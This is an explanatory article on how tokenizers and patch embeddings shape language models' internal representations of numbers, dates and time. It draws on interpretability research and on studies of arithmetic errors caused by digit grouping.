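# How tokenization and patching change a model's internal representation of numbers, positions and time

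## How inputs are cut into tokens and patches

Tokenization divides text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes one at a time. Patching cuts a signal or image, such as a sensor recording or a photograph, into fixed-size blocks, and the model receives each block as one input vector. Both happen before the model computes anything. A compression rule or a fixed block length sets the boundaries, so they seldom follow the structure of a quantity. For example, a model may receive the numeral 1000 as "100" followed by "0", or sixteen hourly temperature readings as a single vector.

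Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, have reported that language models represent numbers on circles, dates along lines and text positions along curves. It is often unclear how much of that structure reflects the quantity itself and how much comes from chunking, decimal notation or the training data. Answering this requires some knowledge of how chunking works and of a few tools for examining a model's internal state.

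### From text to hidden states

A language model has a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 to 260,000 tokens, each with an ID number. A token may be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. Anthropic's *Tokens*, a lesson for Claude users, compares three ways of cutting the sentence "The tokenizer rocks." One token per character gives 20 tokens, which makes the sentence slow and expensive to process. One token per word gives four, counting the period, but requires a huge vocabulary to cover rare words. Most tokenizers use an approach between these two, which gives five tokens here.

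The ID numbers carry no meaning, so tokens 9906 and 9907 are next to each other in a list but need not be related. The model therefore looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding, which commonly holds about 4,000 numbers. Training adjusts these vectors, but nothing in the standard procedure ties the vector for a number to that number's value. In *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) ask how often the token "153" would have to appear in training before a model could learn how it differs from "154".

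The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the most recent token's hidden state into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, which is called next-token prediction. To write text, the model picks a token using those probabilities, appends it and runs again.

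In a causal language model, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. If 1000 is split into "100" and "0", only the hidden state for "0" can contain information about both tokens.

### Byte-pair encoding on numerals

Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

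Suppose a corpus has only four different numerals: 2020 appears ten times, 100 six times, and 2021 and 101 once each. Every digit starts as its own token. The pair "2", "0" occurs 21 times, twice in each 2020 and once in 2021, so it merges first.

| Merge | Pair | Count | 2020 | 2021 | 100 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 0 | 21 | 20, 20 | 20, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 20 + 20 | 10 | 2020 | 20, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
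| 3 | 1 + 0 | 7 | 2020 | 20, 2, 1 | 10, 0 | 10, 1 |
| 4 | 10 + 0 | 6 | 2020 | 20, 2, 1 | 100 | 10, 1 |

After four merges, 2020 is one token and 2021 is three. The tokenizer splits new numerals by replaying the merges in order, so 2010 becomes 20|10, 2011 becomes 20|1|1 and 2100 becomes 2|100. Each merge depends only on frequency, not numeric value, so adjacent values can have different numbers of tokens and boundaries in different places.

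GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, keeps some numerals whole and splits others. According to Buckley (2024), its vocabulary has single tokens for small numbers, for the years 1930 to 2020 and for common round values such as 10000. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) uses 819 single-token numerals between 0 and 999 in GPT-2, so the tokenizer splits the other 181. The splits in longer numerals look arbitrary: 2249 becomes 2|249, 2250 becomes 22|50 and 2251 becomes 225|1. GPT-3 used the same scheme.

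### Number schemes and the models that use them

Later developers fixed the irregularity by limiting how many digits can be grouped together before BPE runs. In most tokenizers, a hand-written pattern first divides the text into pieces such as words, runs of digits and punctuation, and BPE then merges characters only within each piece. The code in docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, a third-party version of OpenAI's tokenizer library, shows that GPT-2's pattern accepts a run of digits of any length, GPT-4's stops after three digits, and that of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, stops after one.

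A tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits needs only ten numeral tokens. One that allows up to three digits per token needs 1,110, because the vocabulary must hold 10 one-digit, 100 two-digit and 1,000 three-digit strings, including ones like "007". Longer tokens shorten the sequence, but the tokenizer must then group digits from either the left or the right.

A pattern that takes three digits at a time from the front groups digits left to right, so 1000 becomes 100|0. Right-to-left grouping produces 1|000, the way people place commas. Under left-to-right grouping, adding a digit to the end of a numeral changes the value its earlier tokens stand for. The token "123" stands for 123 thousand in 123|456 but 1.23 million in 123|456|7. Under right-to-left grouping, the final token always holds the hundreds, tens and units. Singh and Strouse (2024) imposed right-to-left grouping on GPT-3.5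 and GPT-4 by inserting commas, which improved their arithmetic.

When a tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left on each side of a decimal point, the groups after the point always line up with place value, because the first one covers tenths to thousandths. The groups before the point line up only when the number of digits there is a multiple of three. *Benford's Curse* (2025) illustrates three-digit tokenization with 2718281.828459045, which becomes 271|828|1|.|828|459|045.

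This table combines the patterns in the docs.rs code with model lists from four sources: Buckley; Singh and Strouse; Dutulescu and colleagues; and *Benford's Curse*.

| Scheme | 12345 becomes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| BPE with no digit limit | whatever the merges produce | GPT-2, GPT-3, Claude 2.1 |
| One token per digit | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 1 and 2, Qwen 2.5 and 3 |
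| Up to three digits, left to right | 123, 45 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, gpt-oss, Llama 3, OLMo 2, DeepSeek V3 |
| Up to three digits, right to left | 12, 345 | Claude 3 and 3.5 (inferred) |

Buckley also lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro under left-to-right grouping, although Google's open Gemma models use single-digit tokens. Models with the same scheme can still split a number differently. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) gives token counts for numbers just before and after a digit is added. Llama 3 uses one token for both 99 and 100, while Gemma and Qwen use two for 99 and three for 100. Mistral and Microsoft's Phi use three and four, because their tokenizers put a separate space token before the number.

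The evidence for the Claude entry is indirect because Anthropic has not published its tokenizer. Buckley asked Claude 3 to copy "1000" under different limits on output length. Claude returned nothing with a limit of one token, "1" with two and "1000" with three. This fits an unidentified opening token followed by "1" and then "000". Left-to-right grouping would have produced "100" first.

Documentation for models released in 2026 is uneven. The model list in docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.7.1*, a later version of the same third-party library, gives GPT-5 through GPT-5.6 the same vocabulary as GPT-4o, which implies that they split numbers into three-digit tokens from the left. OpenAI had not confirmed GPT-6's tokenizer when Willison (2026) reported a test by the programmer William Liu. Three GPT-6 models gave the same token counts as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on all 31 sample texts, so the tokenizer has probably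 not changed. DeepSeek V4 keeps V3's vocabulary, according to *tiktoken*, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 keeps K2's. The pattern for K2, K2.5 and K2.6 in docs.rs' *llm-tokenizer 1.4.0* groups digits from the left, up to three at a time.

Claude's tokenization is harder to determine. Anthropic announced an updated tokenizer with Opus 4.7 that can produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input. A blogger's test, *opus 4.7* (2026), found higher token counts for English prose and source code but the same counts for digits. PlayCode (2026), a software vendor, found that Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 share one tokenizer.

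These counts cannot show from which end digits are grouped, because 12|345 and 123|45 are both two tokens. PyPI's *ctok*, an unofficial reconstruction of Claude's token counts, displays 12|345 but is not presented as showing where Claude places the boundary. The direction in the 2026 Claude models is therefore undisclosed, and continuity with Claude 3 is an assumption. PlayCode also found identical counts for three Gemini 3 Flash models, but these were totals for prose, code and structured data, which do not reveal how the tokenizer splits digits.

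### Patches and bins

A time series or an image consists of numbers, so a model can take in the values directly, without a vocabulary. Suppose a series holds 512 hourly temperatures. With a patch length of 16, the first patch contains readings 1 to 16. The stride is the distance between the starts of consecutive patches. A stride of 16 gives 32 patches with no overlap, and a stride of 8 gives 63 patches, each sharing half its readings with the next. In general, a series of length L with patch length P and stride S yields (L − P)/S + 1 patches, rounded down.

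A linear embedding turns each patch into a vector. If x is the list of 16 readings, the embedding is Wx + b, where W is a learned matrix with 16 columns and b is a learned vector. Each reading multiplies the column for its place in the patch. If the series shifts by one hour, every reading multiplies a different column, and some readings move into the next patch. Whether the model treats the original and shifted series alike depends on what W and the later layers have learned.

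Images work the same way in two dimensions. Cutting a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 16 by 16 gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in total. Each patch holds 768 numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Many models that accept both images and text send the patches through a separate image network before they reach the language model. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that has no such network and instead projects image patches, and 40-millisecond slices of raw audio, directly into the space of the text embeddings.

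The alternative for time series is binning, which turns each value into a token. The procedure first rescales the series, for example by dividing each value by the series' average absolute value. It then splits a fixed range into bins and replaces each value with the number of its bin. If the range runs from −5 to 5 in 100 bins, each 0.1 wide, and the average absolute value is 200, a reading of 474 rescales to 2.37 and falls in the bin from 2.3 to 2.4. That bin's midpoint, 2.35, converts back to 470 in the original units. Any reading above 1,000 falls in the last bin, however large.

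Patching puts many time steps into one vector but keeps their exact values at the input, while binning keeps one token per time step but rounds the values. With binning, the model must also learn from data that bin 74 is next to bin 75, just as it must learn that 153 is next to 154.

### Tools for examining hidden states

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from hidden states or embeddings. A linear probe for a number's value computes w · h + b, where h is the hidden state and the weights w and constant b are learned in training. Researchers then test it on numerals not used in training. For categories, the probe computes one such score per category and picks the highest. *Convergent Evolution* trains linear probes to predict the remainder of a number after division by T from its embedding. It scores them with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 100 per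 cent is perfect agreement. GPT-2's embeddings score 99.9 per cent when T is 10, where the remainder is the last digit, and −9.4 per cent when T is 7. A high score shows that a linear formula can extract the information, but not whether the model uses it.

A causal intervention addresses that gap by changing a hidden state while the model is running and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If a direction in the hidden state carries the first number in "7 + 5 =", replacing the value along that direction with its value when the first number is 8 should change the answer from 12 to 13. If the answer stays at 12, either the direction does not carry that number in this task or the model has another copy elsewhere.

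Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to choose a property in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, which often has many times more entries than the hidden state has dimensions. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many entries at once. Researchers call the entries features and interpret each one by looking at the inputs that activate it. One feature might respond to years and another to numerals ending in 5. A continuous quantity can be spread over many features, each covering part of its range.

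### The discrete Fourier transform

Researchers use the discrete Fourier transform to find repeating patterns in number representations. It rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. For ten values x₀ to x₉, the strength of the wave that completes k cycles over the list is the size of

X_k = Σ x_n · e^(−2πikn/10), summed over n from 0 to 9.

The exponential combines a cosine and a sine, so the sum detects a wave wherever its peak falls. The wave's period is 10/k steps, which is ten steps for k = 1, five for k = 2 and two for k = 5. When k is 0, the sum is the total of the list. For real values, k = 6 to 9 repeat the strengths of k = 4 to 1, so k = 0 to 5 are enough.

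Suppose one coordinate of a model's embeddings for the numerals 0 to 9 is 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The transform then has strength 5 at k = 0, which reflects the average, strength 5 at k = 5, which is the wave of period two, and strength zero at every other k.

Now suppose the coordinate equals the number itself, from 0 to 9. Nothing in this list repeats, yet the strengths for k = 1 to 5 are about 16.2, 8.5, 6.2, 5.3 and 5.0. The wave of period two is as strong as in the even–odd list. Reproducing a straight line takes every wave, so a strong wave at one period is weak evidence of a periodic representation unless it is clearly stronger than the waves at neighbouring periods.

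## What counts as distorting a quantity

Researchers often describe several effects of tokenization together as damage to numbers, though these effects have different causes and need different tests. *GeoNum* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that tokenization "disrupts geometric continuity", and *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey, calls byte-pair encoding "mathematically destructive" for numbers.

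### Splitting, folding and uneven spacing

Splitting, a property of the input, occurs when a quantity takes up two or more tokens or patches and no single one of them determines its value.

Folding and uneven spacing are properties of a representation. In folding, two distant values have the same or nearly the same representation, while values between them have different ones. On a clock face, 1:00 and 13:00 share a position, and 7:00 lies on the opposite side. In uneven spacing, values stay in order, but equal differences take up unequal distances. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 50 to 100.

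Both definitions depend on what "distant" means for the quantity. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) define a feature as a set of values together with a distance between any two of them. Their weaker standard for a representation is a continuous one-to-one match with those values, which keeps the overall shape, so a line of values becomes a curve and a circle becomes a loop. Their stricter standard is an isometry, which also keeps the distances, up to a choice of unit. Folding that makes two values coincide fails both standards, while uneven spacing fails only the stricter one.

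Distances here run along the curve, not straight across it, so values can be evenly spaced along a curve that bends. Bending can even be useful, because if one coordinate holds z and another holds z², a linear formula can compute any quadratic function of z, which it cannot do when the representations lie on a straight line.

### The same numbers under three schemes

Right-to-left grouping into three-digit tokens splits a numeral between 1000 and 999999 into the number of whole thousands and the remainder. The numerals 2000 and 7000 become 2|000 and 7|000, so they end in the same token although they are 5,000 apart. The numeral 1999 becomes 1|999, which shares no token with 2|000 although the two numbers differ by only one. Nothing in the vocabulary relates "999" to "000".

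As n increases, q stays the same for 1,000 numbers and then goes up by one. Meanwhile r counts from 0 to 999 and starts again, so it folds n with a period of 1,000. The other schemes cut in different places:

| Scheme | 1999 | 2000 | 7000 | 20000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to left | 1, 999 | 2, 000 | 7, 000 | 20, 000 |
| Left to right | 199, 9 | 200, 0 | 700, 0 | 200, 00 |
| Single digits | 1, 9, 9, 9 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 7, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

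When each digit is its own token, the last token repeats every 10 integers. 1999 and 2000 differ in all four tokens, while 2000 and 7000 differ in only one. Left-to-right grouping does better on 1999 and 2000, because their first tokens are the consecutive numbers 199 and 200. But 20000 also starts with the token "200", because left-to-right grouping doesn't fix a token's place value. The calculator module that *IGC* (2025) adds to Llama 3.1 must therefore find where a number ends and shift the digits to get the right magnitude.

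With right-to-left grouping, the last token of a numeral always has the same place value, but the first token's place value depends on how many tokens follow it. In a causal model, the hidden state for "2" cannot depend on later tokens, so it is the same whether the 2 stands for two thousand or two million.

The cut also makes some properties of a number easier to read than others. Since 1,000 is a multiple of 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10, r alone determines the last digit of n and whether n is even, but whether n is a multiple of 3 or 7 depends on both q and r. The written digits are therefore one possible source of the periodic structure that researchers have measured in many models' number representations.

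### Lost information and changed form

All of these schemes preserve the number. Lesci, Meister and colleagues explain in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) that developers design tokenizers so that joining the tokens returns the original text exactly. In Ni's example of destruction, the tokenizer splits neighbouring numerals irregularly, which makes a consistent rule for place value harder to learn but removes no information.

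A linear patch embedding, h = Wx + b, is reversible if W has full column rank, which means that no column of W is a weighted sum of the others. In that case

x = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(h − b)

recovers every reading. The embedding needs at least as many dimensions as the patch has values. Sixteen readings can fit in a 512-dimensional vector without loss, but 768 pixel values cannot. At least 256 independent patterns of pixel values would then leave the vector unchanged. Readings outside every patch are lost too. Without padding, a series of 520 readings fills 32 patches of 16, and the model never receives the remaining eight.

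Binning loses information by design. The bins described earlier are each 20 units wide after rescaling. Readings of 461 and 479 get the same token, so no later layer can distinguish them, and both convert back to 470.

Strictly speaking, later layers almost never discard information that the input preserved. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard causal transformer with random initial weights, trained by gradient descent, two different prompts produce different hidden states at their last tokens with probability one.

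The proof treats the squared distance between the two states as a function of the model's weights. This function is smooth enough that it must be zero either for all weights or only on a set of zero volume. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one set of weights that gives the two prompts different states. Random weights almost never fall in a set of zero volume, and the proof also shows that training does not move them into one. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. The guarantee can fail if the model rounds its internal values or if two tokens have identical embeddings. It covers prompts from a finite vocabulary but not patches of continuous values.

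So the state for "000" in 2|000 almost certainly differs from the state for "000" in 7|000. The theorem does not establish how large the difference is or how a model could use it. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers a prompt position by position, trying vocabulary tokens until one reproduces the observed state. A single layer cannot run such a search. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise holds that the states determine the input and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

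Most complaints about distortion are therefore about how easily a value can be read. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this idea a precise form, using encrypted messages as their example. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original, in the usual mathematical sense, but a reader without unlimited computing power can get very little from it. They define the usable information that X gives about Y as

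I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where V is the set of prediction methods the reader may use. H_V(Y) is the lowest average error any of those methods achieves without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. With no limit on the methods, this is the ordinary measure of shared information. With only linear predictions and a fixed amount of uncertainty, it is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear probe explains.

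Computation can increase usable information, as decryption does. A layer that combines q and r can likewise make n easier to read without adding anything to the input. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

The two measures can give very different results for a split number. Suppose n is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9,999. Identifying it takes about 13.3 bits, of which r supplies 10, or three quarters, and q supplies 3.3. But the best estimate of n from r alone, 4,500 + r, explains only 1 per cent of the variance in n, while the best estimate from q explains 99 per cent. A probe for magnitude could therefore fail almost completely on a token that contains three of the four digits.

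### Which standard suits which quantity

Jin and colleagues propose that a representation Φ should satisfy ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ ≤ K·|x − y| for some constant K. Close numbers must then have close representations. However, the condition only limits how far apart two representations can be, so it allows folding. Even a representation that maps every number to the same point would satisfy it.

The same paper's encoding, GeoNum, maps the fractional part of a number onto a circle, where 2.99 is as close to 2.01 as it is to 3.01. Other coordinates have to separate 2.99 from 2.01, and these violate the proposed condition. By the published formula, the units coordinate is 9.99 for the number 9.99 but 0.01 for 10.01, so the encoding jumps at every multiple of ten, much as the written digits do.

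Ni's stricter standard is that a representation should preserve order and magnitude and treat 0.5, 1/2 and 50% as equivalent. This suits arithmetic, but a language model must also reproduce text as written, so it cannot discard the difference between "0.5" and "50%".

A more general approach is to ask what the number is used for. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (S. S. Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by the changes they can undergo and still serve their purpose. The labels on a nominal scale can be replaced with any other distinct labels. Changes to an ordinal scale must preserve order, changes to an interval scale must also preserve the relative sizes of differences, and changes to a ratio scale must also preserve the ratios between values.

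Prices form a ratio scale, because zero means no cost and $20 is twice $10. Stevens allows logarithms only for ratio scales. A logarithmic line puts $1 and $2 as far apart as $500 and $1,000, which is useful for comparing percentage discounts. An evenly spaced line makes it easier to add up a bill, and it can also include a price of zero.

Calendar years form an interval scale. Their zero is a convention, so the year 2000 is not twice the year 1000, and the logarithm of a year's number means little. Elapsed time does have a true zero, so its logarithm is meaningful. In GPT-2, Modell and colleagues found the years 1900 to 1999 in almost perfect order along a curve, with recent years spread further apart. They then measured each year by log(2019 − year), using the year of GPT-2's release, and found that distances on this scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. On this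 scale, the step from 1990 to 1991 is about four times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Whether the curve counts as uneven therefore depends on the scale used to measure time. The researchers tried the logarithmic scale after an even one had fitted poorly, so the match suggests but does not establish that GPT-2 represents time this way.

A phone number is a label with no magnitude, so folding and uneven spacing can't distort it. Placing consecutive phone numbers close together would only make them easier to confuse. The representation must preserve the digits and their order, and splitting the number changes neither. Left-to-right grouping splits the American number 2125550199 into 212|555|019|9, which happens to isolate the area code.

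A representation of the hour of the day should be circular. The distance between hours x and y is the smaller of |x − y| and 24 − |x − y|, so 23:00 and 1:00 are two hours apart, whereas an evenly spaced line would put them 22 hours apart. None of Stevens's four scales is circular. The hours since some starting midnight equal 24q + r, where q counts days and r is the hour, which is the same arithmetic as for split numerals. Wrapping around every 24 hours is useful because traffic, temperature and sleep repeat daily, whereas prices have no comparable cycle of 1,000. Even for time, some tasks also need q, since r alone would make a delay of 26 hours look like a delay of two.

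Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that a numeral's scale depends on the question being asked. At a reception where guests received consecutively numbered raffle tickets, the winning number was 126. One guest compared it with her own ticket, treating it as a label, and then remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room, treating it as a count. One author, who held ticket 56, treated it as a rank when he concluded that he had arrived too early to win. Numerals appear in all these roles in the text a language model processes, so no single spacing between numbers is correct for every use. Anyone who claims that a representation distorts a quantity therefore has to name the task it makes harder.

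### Changing only the cut

A representation may suit its task badly for reasons other than chunking. Chunking is responsible only if changing how the input is split into tokens or patches, and nothing else, would change the representation.

Month names show why this needs testing. Language models place them on a circle, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) found the same circle in much simpler models, which learn one vector per word from how often words appear near each other. These models never split a month's name, so the folding comes from the data, and it is appropriate because months repeat every year. How often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them, and the paper proves that this regularity produces a circle for months and a rippled curve for years. The circle persisted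 when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season.

Lesci and colleagues pose the causal question for words by asking how a trained model differs from the one a different tokenizer would have produced. They prove that the choice of tokenizer would not affect a string's probability if training always produced perfect models. Because real models are imperfect, they estimated the effect by comparing character sequences that barely made it into the vocabulary with others that barely missed. In models with 850 million parameters, giving a string its own token makes it about 2.7 times as probable. This estimate covers only the models' output, and two models could assign the same probabilities and still have different hidden states.

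Researchers can also train the alternative models. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) released fourteen models with the same architecture, data, training budget and initialization but different existing tokenizers. These tokenizers split both words and digits differently, so a difference in how two of the models represent numbers could come from either kind of splitting.

Changing the input to one trained model takes less compute than training new ones. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) does this by adding commas to numbers to change how their digits are grouped. Separators such as "#" worked about as well as commas, so the benefit did not depend on commas being familiar. This method shows how a model responds to a new grouping, but not what it would have learned by training on that grouping from the start. To find that out, researchers would need to train two models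 that differ only in how their tokenizers group digits, and compare their hidden states for the same numbers.

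## Split digits and arithmetic errors

Schoolbook addition works on one column of digits at a time, but one token can hold digits from several columns. For example, a model with tokens of up to three digits reads and writes 5,432,198 + 7,654,321 = 13,086,519 in one of two forms, depending on whether its tokenizer groups digits from the left or the right.

| | Right to left | Left to right |
|---|---|---|
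| First addend | 5, 432, 198 | 543, 219, 8 |
| Second addend | 7, 654, 321 | 765, 432, 1 |
| Sums of the groups | 12, 1086, 519 | 1308, 651, 9 |
| Answer | 13, 086, 519 | 130, 865, 19 |

When digits are grouped from the right, the schoolbook method still works, with groups in place of single digits. The last groups add up to 519. The middle groups add up to 1086, which gives 086 and a carry of 1, and the first group of the answer is 5 + 7 + 1 = 13. Each token of the answer depends on the two tokens in the same place and on a carry.

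Grouping from the left breaks this pattern. The groups add up to 1308, 651 and 9, and none of these is a token in the answer. Because the answer has one more digit than the addends, each of its tokens starts one place higher than the corresponding token in the addends. The token "865" joins the last digit of 1308 to the first two digits of 651, and "19" joins the last digit of 651 to the 9.

The problem disappears when the answer has no more digits than the addends. For example, 2,345,198 + 5,432,321 = 7,777,519 becomes 234|519|8 + 543|232|1 = 777|751|9, where each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups in the same position. So if left-to-right grouping causes errors, they should be most common when the answer has an extra digit.

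### Commas in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Researchers suspected that tokenizers interfered with arithmetic before anyone tested the direction in which digits are grouped. In 2021 and 2022, some put spaces or commas between digits so that each digit had its own token. Dutulescu and colleagues also cite controlled experiments from 2024 in which single-digit tokens consistently improved arithmetic.

Singh and Strouse tested the effect of digit-grouping direction on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used 90 random addition problems with addends of seven to nine digits, so that every addend took up three tokens, and showed the models eight solved examples before each problem. Putting commas in the problems, examples and answers to force right-to-left grouping raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent.

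In a larger set of 1,300 problems, 400 had answers longer than both addends. Without commas, GPT-3.5 solved only 8.25 per cent of these, compared with 94 per cent of the other 900. In nearly all the failures on the longer answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. In the example above, this would give an answer such as 130|465|19. Left-to-right grouping pushes the fourth digit, which is the last digit of 1308, into the second token.

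GPT-3.5 seems to have been guessing this digit. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability across possible tokens. It was about 2.06 for the second token, compared with 2.30 for an even choice among ten digits. The correct token was among the five most probable in about half of the failures, as random guessing would produce.

However, misaligned groups do not always cause errors. In 600 of the 900 easier problems, the addends had different lengths, so their groups did not line up. For example, 12,345,678 + 1,234,567 becomes 123|456|78 + 123|456|7. GPT-3.5 made only 56 errors across all 900 problems, so it must have solved more than 90 per cent of these 600. It failed when the groups of the answer lined up with those of neither addend.

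Singh and Strouse also tested several other explanations:

- **Extra computation.** Commas add tokens, and each token gives the model another step of computation. But separators placed from the left, as in 830#208#0, add just as many tokens and did not help. Neither did extra spaces around the plus and equals signs.
- **Carries.** Accuracy did not fall as the number of carries rose.
- **Rare numbers.** An earlier study had found that GPT-J, an open model from 2021, did better on numbers that were common in its training data. In GPT-3.5, 56 per cent of the wrong tokens were more common than the right ones, judging by the order in which BPE had created them. Chance would give 50 per cent.

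The models could also regroup the digits themselves. When the solved examples led them to rewrite the problem with commas before answering, they did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. Using commas only in the answer helped less.

Commas regroup the digits in both the problem and the answer, which makes the two effects hard to separate. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) separates them by training models that read and write in different tokens. Separators placed from the right also mark thousands and millions, which could help a model keep track of place value even if tokenization itself didn't cause the errors. The control with separators placed from the left is also weak, because hardly anyone writes numbers that way. GPT-3.5 sometimes added zeros to the end of such numbers, as if to correct them.

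The gap between the two groupings narrowed in GPT-4's June 2023 version and widened again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models are better at overcoming the grouping, but they had to assume which models were larger.

### Alignment and carries in longer sums

Later models still made errors in long additions. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits and give only the answer. Most of the models made some errors at 20 digits, and accuracy fell further as the numbers grew. Two types of error accounted for 88 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's wrong answers, 63 per cent of GPT-5's and 92 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

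In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. For example, an answer to 555555 + 123456 that starts with 567900 is consistent with adding 5555550 and 123456. In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10.

Misalignment errors show clear signs of the tokenizer's influence, because the slip was usually one token long. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which have three-digit tokens, most often slipped by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models, which have single-digit tokens, typically slipped by one. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that no number ended in a shorter token.

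The mismatch in the seven-digit example would not produce this pattern, because two random numbers of equal length have an answer with an extra digit about 60 per cent of the time, whether or not their length is a multiple of three. The short token at the end therefore seems to be a separate source of error. Single-digit tokenizers never leave a shorter token, but the models that use them made more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help with alignment if they are all the same length. This may be because a 60-digit number takes up only 20 three-digit tokens, compared with 60 single-digit ones, so the model has fewer positions to match.

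Accuracy can fall with length under any tokenizer, because longer sums contain more close carries. Bie and colleagues modelled errors on these carries as independent, so a model that gets each one wrong with probability p gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Close carries arise in columns that add up to 9 or 10, which are about a fifth of all columns, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. With an error rate of 1 per cent per close carry, the model would solve 86 per cent of such sums. The formula roughly matched where the first carry error occurred, although several models did better than it predicts on the last close carry.

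Carries are hard partly because models write the answer from the left, while carries come from the right. In the seven-digit example, a model must choose between 12 and 13 million before it has written any of the lower digits. The carry depends on what those digits add up to as a fraction of a million:

0.432198 + 0.654321 = 1.086519

The whole-number part, 1, is the carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues propose in *The Shape of Addition* (2026) that a model holds a noisy estimate of the full quantity and rounds it down. An estimate of 0.99 would then give 12 million instead of 13 million. They tested this on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B, and errors clustered where the quantity was close to a whole number. Qwen3 reads and writes one digit per token, so three-digit groups cannot have caused these errors. Decimal notation and writing from the left are enough to produce them.

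Token boundaries affect where carry errors appear. GPT-3.5 made 81 errors in Singh and Strouse's larger set, excluding problems with longer answers and no commas. In 77, a digit was off by one, nearly always the last digit of a token, which receives the carry from the next token. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes the underlying trade-off. For 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens must compute all of 578, including any carries, in one step. A model with single-digit tokens can produce the 5 first and leave the rest for later steps, but it must anticipate a carry at every digit.

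### Subtraction, multiplication and comparison

Some arithmetic errors occur even when no number is split. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tested eight pretrained models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, mainly on numbers that each model's tokenizer keeps whole. Qwen3-8B solved almost all additions but only about 57 per cent of subtractions, and nearly all its failures were on problems with a negative answer.

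The models often computed the right number but left out the minus sign. On problems with negative answers, OLMo-2-32B was right 14 per cent of the time, or 97 per cent if missing signs are ignored. In three models, a linear probe on the last layer predicted with at least 99 per cent accuracy whether the answer should be negative, so the information was there but often did not reach the output. The versions trained to follow instructions scored between 88 and 100 per cent. Jobanputra and colleagues suspect that this training included examples of negative answers, as OLMo-2's training data did. Numbers split into several tokens showed the same pattern, so splitting is not the main cause.

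Multiplication is harder than addition for the same pair of numbers, and tokenization alone cannot explain the difference, because the numbers are split into the same tokens. Adding two n-digit numbers takes about n column sums, while long multiplication takes n² products of digits. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), leading models stayed above 50 per cent accuracy through eight-digit multiplication and smaller ones collapsed at four digits, though both could add numbers of that size. Encoding still matters for some operations. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models did much better on multiplication and division with BitTokens, which encode each number as a single token, than with single-digit tokens, but no better on addition.

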